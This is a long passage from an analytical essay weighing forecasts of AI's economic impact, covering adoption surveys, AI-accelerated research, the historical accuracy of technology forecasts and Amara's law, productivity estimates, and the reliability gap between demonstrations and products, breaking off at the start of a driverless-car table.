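Hours of use are a better measure of how far AI has changed people's work than the share of people who use it. The 2024 survey implied that Americans used generative AI in only 0.5 to 3.5% of their working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. More recent figures are higher. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans used generative AI in May 2026. But Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World*, based on surveys up to early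 2026, estimates that American workers used it in only about 5.2% of their working hours, or just over two hours a week.

Nielsen's European figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Workers in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands used AI for about half as large a share of their hours as Americans did. Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States, but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Mostly the same chatbots are sold in all these countries, so their capability cannot explain most of the difference.

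Another of their examples supports their view less well. For almost a year, OpenAI had offered models that reason at length before answering, yet fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then began switching to such a model automatically when a question called for it, and use rose sharply. People can ignore a capability for a long time, but a developer can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption with a single product update.

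The AI Futures Project doubts that hours measure importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon and a chatbot's answer to a single question could decide a major policy. It is right that 5% of hours need not mean 5% of the possible effect. But a reorganisation like the one electric motors brought would change what people do for most of the day, and that change would probably show up in hours of use.

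Surveys of AI use within a single profession can produce very different results. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap is probably due mainly to differences in who was surveyed and what they were asked, so neither figure is enough to settle the dispute.

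### Firms

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. About 18% said they did in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. Until late 2025, the Bureau asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. It then began asking about any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the reported share jumped because the new question covered more uses. Figures from before the change are not comparable with these.

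An increase of four percentage points in eight months is six points a year. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, which is faster than electric motors spread through factories. But the motor figures measure how much of the work electricity did, while the Bureau counts a firm as using AI even if one manager occasionally drafts an advertisement with a chatbot. The survey may also miss employees who use AI without telling anyone.

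*How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT use in organisations, concludes that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", because firms are still learning where AI belongs in their work. It also warns that large firms, and those whose assets are mostly intangible, such as software and know-how, may be better placed to benefit. If so, the gap between firms could widen even though all of them can buy the same models.

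### AI that speeds up AI research

The companies that develop AI face few of these obstacles. They are skilled at using it, and regulators rarely have to approve their internal tools. The AI Futures Project expects them to begin recursive self-improvement between 2027 and 2035. They could then use the resulting systems to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

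Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its staff moved from copying short snippets of code out of chatbots to letting agents write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that, by Anthropic's own count, its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025, and each person produces eight times as much code. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced. Most of the increase came after late July, and Willison guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

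These figures measure code and spending, which can rise much faster than research does. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen while code output rises eightfold. If coding took a share $s$ of the time a project needed, and AI makes that part $k$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

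$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

With $s=0.5$ and $k=8$, the factor is 1.78. Even if every extra line of code were as useful as the old ones, the pace would double only if coding had taken at least 57% of the time. The rest of the time goes to choosing questions, waiting for experiments to run and interpreting results.

The research institute METR tested AI agents on a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that METR estimated each further 1% improvement would take a person about 16 hours, or $2,500, but stressed that this was very uncertain. By that estimate, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4% from human researchers. METR let each of six AI models spend up to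 $10,000 on improving a recent record, and they made only small contributions.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), Cunningham and Shetty compare such agents to an apple-picking robot that can reach only the low branches. The robot saves a great deal of labour once, but it can't keep increasing the harvest unless someone builds a taller one. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, describes a similar limit. AI agents did all the engineering needed to investigate questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

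The loop becomes self-sustaining only if each gain leads to another at least as large. Suppose better AI makes research 10% faster, and the extra research improves AI enough to add a further gain of $10r$%, then $10r^2$%, and so on. If $r$ is less than 1, the gains add up to

$$10+10r+10r^2+\dots=\frac{10}{1-r}\ \text{percent}.$$

The gains total 20% and then stop if $r=0.5$, but they never die away if $r$ is 1 or above. Real research is messier than this. Tom Cunningham and eight other economists have worked on a series of models of how AI may speed up its own development. METR (2026) says it is interested in the subject because it wants to learn whether capabilities will start to grow faster than they have over the past five years.

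The low branches and the missing doubling suggest that $r$ is still below 1 but do not prove it, because a loop with $r$ above 1 would also begin with small gains. A better test is whether each new generation of models speeds up research by more than the one before.

Even if AI could sustain its own improvement, that would not determine how quickly the rest of the economy changes. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Technologik distinguishes how fast models improve from their wider effects, which depend on adoption, and suspects that better models will remove fewer of the obstacles to adoption than people assume.

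### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides have made testable forecasts. When the AI 2027 team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, they say it will look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. This makes their view harder to refute than that of the AI Futures Project, which has said when it expects AI to improve itself.

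An earlier forecast gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, wrote the scenario *What 2026 looks like*. Narayanan and Kapoor judge his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but his predictions about its social effects mostly wrong, and they report that he has conceded the errors about social effects. This is only one scenario, but its errors are where we would expect them from Narayanan and Kapoor's four steps.

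Data on hours of use could help distinguish the two views within a few years. If Americans used generative AI in about 2% of their working hours in August 2024, the middle of the estimated range, and 5.2% around early 2026, the share has grown by about two percentage points a year, but it has also roughly doubled each year. Two estimates are too few to tell which pattern will continue. Steady growth would bring the share to about 12% in early 2029, and yearly doubling would bring it to more than 40%. A share near 12%, together with continued rapid progress on benchmarks, would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. So would a continuing need for engineers to fit AI into each customer's business.

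The AI Futures Project's case would be much stronger if companies began adopting new systems without that help, or if AI developers measured a sustained doubling of their pace and each new model then raised it further. If hospitals, courts and air traffic control changed rapidly soon afterwards, that would be the most direct evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect rules and institutions to hold AI back there however capable it becomes.

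## Whether long-run effects are usually underestimated

According to the second half of Amara's law, people tend to underestimate a technology's long-run effects. Defenders of this claim tend to cite electricity or the internet, but those examples cannot show how often people expect too little, because they leave out the technologies that failed. A fair test needs forecasts recorded in advance, both for technologies that succeeded and for ones that did not.

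### Four combinations of error

According to Amara's law, people tend to expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. The other three combinations of too much and too little have also happened. This table uses a nearer and a farther forecast for each technology.

| | Too much expected in the long run | Too little expected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Too much expected in the short run | Supersonic airliners. Near: Boeing's model in service by the mid-1970s; Congress cancelled it in 1971. Far: 500 supersonic airliners by 1990; airlines flew 14 Concordes. | The internet. Near: the share prices of March 2000; the Nasdaq index lost more than three quarters of its value by late 2002. Far: no more economic effect than the fax machine by 2005; it had much more. |
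| Too little expected in the short run | American nuclear power. Near: 40 gigawatts by 1980; about 52. Far: half of all electricity by 2000; about 20%. | Mobile phones. Near and far: 900,000 in use in 2000; the United States alone passed that number in 1987 and had about 109 million in 2000. |

The US Federal Aviation Administration forecast the 500 supersonic airliners in the 1960s. The Atomic Energy Commission made both nuclear forecasts in a 1962 report to President Kennedy. The consulting firm McKinsey produced the mobile phone forecast for the telephone company AT&T in the early 1980s. When *The Economist* recalled it in 1999, the world's mobile networks were gaining 900,000 subscribers every three days.

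Nuclear power would be classified differently if one picked different forecasts. Lorenz and Wright quote two from 1955 in *When trying to predict the future, watch for 'dog poop'*. The president of a vacuum cleaner company thought nuclear-powered models would probably exist in ten years, and a boiler manufacturers' representative said that combining a reactor with a home boiler was "no longer a problem". Judged by these, people expected too much even in the short run. A 1967 forecast listed in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* was that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. This must mean nuclear power, since the six member countries already had far more capacity of other kinds. In 2000 those six had about 90,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, a quarter of the forecast.

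The internet fits Amara's law only because different people made the two errors. Investors in 2000 overestimated its short-run effects, and Krugman in 1998 underestimated its long-run effects, as David's account of enthusiasts and disappointed critics would suggest. Two technologies within AI have a similar history.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It used six grammar rules and a 250-word vocabulary, as Wang notes in *Technological predictions*. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

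The organisers had chosen sentences that the six rules could handle. Ordinary text is full of words with several meanings, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that no set of rules could choose between them reliably. His example was "The box was in the pen". A reader knows the pen must be a child's playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program would need an encyclopedia's worth of such facts, and he considered it hopeless to try to supply them.

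In 1966 ALPAC, a committee set up by the US agencies funding machine translation research, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and about twice as expensive. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and American funding largely stopped. ALPAC was right about the following decade. Its wording was also more careful than people remember, because it didn't rule out useful machine translation later.

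The approach that eventually worked used almost no hand-written grammar. In the late 1980s a group at IBM gave a computer millions of sentences from the Canadian parliament's proceedings, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence $f$, the program looked for the English sentence $e$ that maximised

$$P(e)\,P(f\mid e).$$

The first factor is the probability that someone would write $e$ in English, and the second is the probability that a translator would turn $e$ into $f$. The program estimated both by counting. If French texts mostly use one word for a playpen and another for a writing pen, the program can usually pick the right one from the counts, without being given any facts about the size of boxes.

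Google launched a free statistical translation service in 2006. In 2016 it began replacing the statistical method with neural networks, which learn the whole mapping from one language to the other. By then Google reported that the service had more than 500 million users and translated over 100 billion words a day.

Dostert was right that computers would translate, but he was wrong about the method, and his date was about half a century too early if one counts from the free service. The statistical idea was older than his demonstration. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had suggested in 1949 that translation might resemble code-breaking, but no one then had the text or computing power to try it properly.

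ALPAC's mistake about the long run was partly economic. The committee compared the supply of human translators with the existing demand, which came mostly from government and science, and found no shortage. When translation became free, people began translating menus, product reviews and messages from relatives, for which hardly anyone would have hired a translator. A forecaster who assumes that a technology's uses will stay the same as its price falls to nothing will underestimate its effect, and this is one of the better arguments for Amara's law. The argument applies only to technologies that become very cheap, which supersonic flight never did.

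### Neural networks

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a machine designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt that learned from examples. After about fifty attempts, a simulation on an IBM computer had learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the device to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". It also reported that later versions were expected to recognise people and instantly translate speech.

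A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It learns by adjusting the weights after each mistake. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot compute certain things however long they train. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which requires a "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$, the machine would have to satisfy

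$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta.$$

Adding the second and third conditions gives $w_1+w_2>2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, which contradicts the fourth condition.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third fires if the first does and the second does not. Minsky and Papert knew that layered machines could do more, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they wrote that in their judgement the extension to several layers would prove "sterile". Many readers treated this guess about future research as if it were a theorem. Most funding was already going to programs built on explicit rules, and only a minority of researchers kept working on neural networks.

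In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a method that works out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. By the 1990s banks were using networks trained this way to read cheques, but researchers preferred different methods for most other tasks. In 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won ImageNet, a contest in recognising photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics processors made for video games. Today's language models are also neural networks.

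The method that eventually worked for machine vision was partly the one Rosenblatt had promised. He was right that a machine could learn to see by adjusting weighted connections. But he lacked the training method and the million or so photographs it needed, and the computers of his time were many orders of magnitude too slow.

Whether people underestimated the long-run effect depends on whose prediction is the benchmark. Neural networks have done far better than Minsky and Papert expected in 1969. But they have still not fulfilled the extravagant promises in the 1958 newspaper report, because no system reproduces itself and there is no agreed evidence that any is conscious.

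Both histories are of technologies that eventually worked, and people writing about AI today have good reason to tell them. It would take a larger sample to know how many other technologies had the same early disappointments and are now forgotten.

### Grading old forecasts in bulk

Three studies graded large collections of long-range forecasts: the Albright review, Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), and Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018).

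| Study | Sample | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations predicted in 1967 for the year 2000 | An average grade of at least "good" from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies predicted in 1991–2000, mostly for 2020 | A proven system, a product on sale or even experimental use, in any advanced country by 2020 | Average mark of 0.76 out of 1 |
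| Mullins | 423 forecasts in six fields, from documents of 1964–2000 | The event came within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted date | 37% for technology, 18% for the economy |

None of the three studies measures whether a technology's effect was larger or smaller than predicted. Albright's judges assessed whether an innovation had materialised. Kott and Perconti decided against grading impact or adoption because an army may not buy a weapon until it has to fight a war. Mullins checked some forecasts of quantities, such as population, but scored them by date.

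The results differ widely mainly because the studies use different scoring rules. Kott and Perconti count a technology predicted for 2020 as a success if it appeared in 2005. Mullins counts a twenty-year forecast as a failure if the event comes seven years early. Kott and Perconti could therefore have found the same 0.76 even if every successful technology had arrived long before its predicted date, so their score doesn't measure whether forecasters expected too little.

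One of the five sources in their sample is a novel, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*. The sample also includes two contradictory forecasts, one that aircraft would carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft and one that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons. Ten senior civilian scientists from the US Army graded the forecasts two years before the deadline. The authors dropped the forecasters' caveats and treated "may be possible if research goes well" as a plain prediction, which if anything made the forecasters look worse.

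Forecasts about sensors, communications and other ways of handling information were more accurate, averaging 0.87, than those about guns, armour and vehicles, which averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti point out that Albright had found the same pattern, with about 80% of forecasts right in computing and communications and fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to the steady trends that computing already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Kay's *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) argues from the futurology of the 1960s that electronics is so exceptional that it misleads people about the pace of change elsewhere. Someone who learned Amara's law from the history of computers may be generalising from the one field where long-range optimism was justified.

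The 1967 list shows how confident such optimistic forecasts could be. Its compilers, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the hundred predictions. Muehlhauser (2017) interprets this as the share they expected to come true. He points to a second list, which Kahn and Wiener called less likely but still gave odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. If they gave every item on the main list a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their lowest to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for digging.

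### Early, late and never

Mullins comes closest to testing for bias, because she calculated how many years off each prediction was. She concluded that long-range forecasts were equally likely to put events too early or too late. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reached the same conclusion about timing in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, an earlier project that Mullins had worked on.

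The balance leaves out predicted events that had not happened. Mullins could calculate an error in years for only 236 of the 423 forecasts. Some of the other 187 forecasts were about quantities that moved in an unexpected direction, but many were about events that had still not happened decades after they were expected. Including those events would raise the share of forecasts that were too optimistic.

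Fifty-eight expert forecasts from a 1964 RAND Corporation survey show how large the effect can be. Only 19 of the predicted events had happened, on average six years earlier than the experts had predicted. Because that average leaves out the other 39, it is weaker evidence that people expect too little than it looks. A few predictions also seemed to describe things that already existed, such as a light rocket weapon for soldiers (the bazooka dates from 1942).

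The 30% rule also allows a larger error for more distant forecasts, three years either way for a ten-year forecast and nine for a thirty-year one, so it is not surprising that Mullins found similar success rates, 33 to 37%, at every range. On her assumptions, random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, but Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, did not find that comparison convincing.

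### Studies that looked at effects

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions about technologies and their effects with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Experts were no more accurate in their own subjects than other people. This supports the view that effects are hard to foresee, but the larger errors could be overestimates or underestimates.

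Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, compared predictions by *Technology Review*, a magazine published by MIT, with worldwide sales, mostly for 2015. In 2001 and in each year from 2003 to 2005, the magazine picked ten technologies that it expected to have a "profound impact" soon. Seven of the 40 picks were too vague to measure. Of the other 33, only four had sales above $10 billion, and 21 were below $1 billion. Eight technologies that had never been on the magazine's lists had passed $10 billion, led by smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

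The magazine's editors thus expected too much of most technologies they named and too little of several they left out. This pattern can make Amara's law seem true when people look at the technologies in daily use, because many of them did surprise the experts. But it gives little support to the law as people usually apply it, to technologies that are already widely discussed.

Funk's comparison has limits. He found the eight missed technologies in the business press, after they had succeeded, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Sales also leave out the value of free services. 2015 was also too early to judge some of the picks. Natural language processing, chosen in 2001, had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion in 2015, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of over $30 billion by the end of 2025. Another pick, "universal translation", was one of the seven that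 Funk excluded.

### The hype cycle

Gartner, a research and consulting firm, sells a popular diagram of how expectations for a new technology change. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), an article by the venture capitalist Michael Mullany in Machine Learning Times, describes its stages. An event triggers interest in the technology, expectations rise to an inflated peak and fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and people then gradually find practical uses. Gartner has published a chart every year since 1995 showing where it thinks various new technologies are on this curve.

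The curve resembles Amara's law, but its height represents expectations rather than effects, so a technology can complete the whole cycle and have only a modest effect. Gartner positions a technology on the curve using stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Mark Raskino of Gartner told the newspaper that a cycle can last 10 to 30 years, so a technology that has spent fifteen years in the trough does not yet contradict the model.

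In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for evidence of the cycle in the academic literature and in Gartner's records. They found inconsistencies in those records and suggested that researchers keep the idea of hype without assuming that it always follows the cycle's curve.

Mullany went through Gartner's annual charts from 2000 onwards, and his firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." The charts had featured more than 200 technologies, and he thought only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, had moved through the stages more or less as the model describes. More than fifty appeared for only one year. *Worth Reading* (2020) lists some of his other conclusions, including that many technologies die and that nobody noticed some major ones even as they became mainstream.

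Machine learning did not follow Gartner's hype curve. Gartner placed it at the peak of inflated expectations in August 2016 (Bushell-Embling, 2016, *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*). According to the curve, a trough should have come next. Individual products disappointed their buyers, but interest and investment in machine learning as a whole kept growing, and ChatGPT raised them much further six years later.

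### The technologies nobody remembers

*The Economist* repeated the exercise in August 2024. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that about six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

If both figures describe the same technologies, then out of every 100 that attract attention, 20 complete the cycle. Those 20 are 40% of the technologies that reach the trough, so 50 reach it and 30 stay there. The other 50 follow a different course, such as steady growth without a slump.

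Survivorship bias is the error of drawing a rule from the cases that succeeded and forgetting those that did not. If 50 technologies disappoint at first and 20 later succeed, someone writing about technologies that overcame early disappointment will find the 20, because people still use them. The writer never comes across the 30 that failed, because they have no users and few historians, and so concludes that it is worth waiting for a disappointing technology to improve. An investor looking at such a technology does not know which group it belongs to, and on these numbers its chance of recovering is 40%.

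A disappointing technology may still be a good investment with a 40% chance of survival, if the technologies that survive have large enough effects. But early disappointment lowers the odds of a large effect, unless the technologies that avoid the trough do even worse. The counts are also imperfect, because Gartner's staff choose which technologies to chart and often rename them, which can make a technology that is still developing seem to have disappeared. Machine translation would probably have been among the thirty in 1975.

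The available evidence does not show that people usually underestimate long-run effects. No study has compared a large set of numerical predictions of effects twenty or more years ahead with what happened. The closest substitutes for such a study suggest that people expect too much of most technologies they single out but badly underestimate a few, which can matter more than all the others combined.

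### What AI would have to do to exceed expectations

A claim that AI's effect will be "larger than expected" means little unless we know whose expectation is meant. Economists' published estimates differ enormously, so the same outcome could far exceed one estimate and fall short of another.

Among the lowest is Daron Acemoglu's, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He starts with the share of the economy's work that current AI could affect, about 19.9%. He multiplies this by the share of that work where firms would find it profitable to use AI within ten years (23%), and by the average cost saving on each such task (14.4%):

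$$0.199\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.0066.$$

Acemoglu estimates that AI would raise total factor productivity by a total of 0.66% over ten years. He thinks even this is too high, because early studies measured savings on tasks that are easy to learn, and he prefers a figure below 0.53%.

Acemoglu's formula is less controversial than the numbers he puts into it. In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework with their own reading of the evidence and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68. Over ten years that median comes to about 7%, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up science or create new products, which people who expect large effects think will bring most of the gain.

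The McKinsey Global Institute estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6 points a year to growth in output per hour until 2040. Goldman Sachs estimated about 1.5 points a year for the United States, for ten years once adoption is widespread. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined whether the world economy could grow ten times as fast as it does now, or about 30% a year. They found this plausible if AI can replace human labour in nearly all work, but thought nobody should be confident of it.

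| Estimate | Predicted effect of AI | What would exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | At most 0.66% on total factor productivity in ten years | More than 0.07 points a year |
| McKinsey | 0.1 to 0.6 points a year on output per hour | More than 0.6 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel (median) | 0.68 points a year on productivity | More than 7% in ten years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points a year on American output per hour | More than 16% in ten years |
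| Erdil and Besiroglu | World output growing by about 30% a year, under certain conditions | World output doubling in less than 2.6 years |

Some of these estimates measure output per hour, and others measure total factor productivity. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker, but total factor productivity excludes that effect, so a given gain is easier to reach in output per hour.

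Computers offer a rough comparison. In the late 1990s, American total factor productivity grew about 0.7 points a year faster than in the first half of the decade. If AI did the same for ten years, it would raise productivity by about 7%. That would be eleven times Acemoglu's estimate and almost exactly Aghion and Bunel's median, but less than half of what Goldman Sachs expected, before adjusting for the difference in measures. Such a result could support Amara's law or count against it, depending on which of these pre-2025 forecasts it is compared with.

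## How far a demonstration is from a dependable product

A system that fails one time in ten can still look excellent in a demonstration, because most demonstrations will go well. Customers use a product thousands of times, so they see the failures. Developers may need years to remove those failures, and forecasters who start from an impressive demonstration often leave those years out of their predictions.

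### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose that a task has $n$ steps, that a system gets each step right with probability $p$, and that any mistake ruins the whole task. If mistakes are independent of each other, the system completes the task with probability $p^n$:

| Chance of getting each step right | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
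| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

All three systems would usually get through a ten-step demonstration. On a 100-step task, the first fails almost two times out of three.

Each row has a tenth as many mistakes as the row above it. If developers halve the error rate every year, moving down one row takes them about 3.3 years, and going from 99% to 99.99% takes 6.6. Rare mistakes are also harder to find. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in $N$ steps, developers need to see about $3N$ steps in a row without an error, because

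$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{3N}\approx e^{-3}\approx 0.05.$$

For one error in 10,000 steps, that means 30,000 clean steps, and they have to start again after every failure they fix.

The calculation underestimates the reliability of systems that can recover from mistakes. If a system notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step effectively becomes 99.9%. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) read samples of failed runs by older and newer AI agents and found that the newer ones were much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating it.

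### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues, working with METR, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. They fitted a curve to each agent's success rate against the human time, and used it to estimate the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons, which are the lengths of task it would complete at those success rates. In their data the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, and both doubled about every seven months.

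Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple model, in which an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, as for an atom that may decay at any moment, and the two horizons have a fixed ratio:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.322$$

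In METR's original measurement, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. An 80% horizon of about 93 minutes would have fit the pattern.

The model failed short tasks more often than it would have if its risk of failure were constant throughout a task, and it did better on long ones. A constant risk would give 94% success on 27-minute tasks, instead of 80%, and 24% on ten-hour tasks, where METR's fitted curve gives about 39%.

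One possible reason is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, for instance because agents are most likely to go wrong when they first interpret the instructions. Ord adopted this view in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve cannot show that the risk falls. Some tasks that take a person an hour are easy for an AI system and others are nearly impossible, and a mix of the two produces the same flat curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

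Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish between these explanations. If the risk within each task were constant, succeeding four times in a row would be as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes would be four times shorter than the ordinary one. An analysis that Zhao cites found it only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. An agent that succeeds once at a task is therefore more likely to succeed again than a constant risk would imply. This is evidence against a falling risk, but only if the runs are independent. The result could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for an AI system.

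METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again won't help with the tasks it always fails. A buyer who knows which tasks it always completes can hand those over with some confidence, but otherwise has to check everything. Finding out which tasks those are may be a large part of the work of turning such a model into a product.

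Nobody has measured horizons at the reliability many products need. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. The two models of failure give very different estimates. Based on the original 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about four minutes if the risk of failure is constant, but about seven seconds if METR's curve is extended far beyond the data. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would reach the length of the present 50% horizon in about two years under the first model and nearly four years under the second.

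METR's estimates for the same model have changed over time. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. METR then corrected a mistake in its method. In the data file used by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* in October 2026, the figures were about 4.9 hours and 49 minutes. The 80% horizon was then 17% of the 50% horizon, up from 9% before the re-estimate. The margin of error on the 80% horizon ran from 21 to 105 minutes.

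In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set contained too few tasks that hard. For Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year, the margin of error on the 50% horizon already ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

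### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

An 80% horizon of three hours describes an AI system's performance on METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result. It doesn't mean that the system can take over 80% of the three-hour jobs in an office. The times are based on skilled people who were new to the task, and an employee who knew the project would often be much faster. METR also found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests mark it.

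Two AI companies have published success rates on their own staff's work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from these rates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

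Part of this gap comes from the difference between newcomers and experienced staff, which METR had estimated could be as much as tenfold. Even a tenfold difference would leave benchmark horizons three or four times too long. Staff also choose what to give an AI system, and probably give it harder work as it improves, so a company's success rate can stay flat while its models get better. Naam is right that benchmark lengths should not be read as lengths of real jobs, but his figures are weaker evidence about the pace of improvement.

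METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities. But when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

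### Driverless cars: from the desert to the first dates

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best got less than eight miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. In November 2007 six completed the Urban Challenge, a 60-mile course on a disused air base where they had to drive among other cars and follow California's traffic rules. Google hired several of the leading engineers and in 2009 began its own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

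Three years of racing had taken the field from failure in an empty desert to success in traffic, and company heads began to give dates:

| Who and when | Promise | What followed |
|---|---|---|
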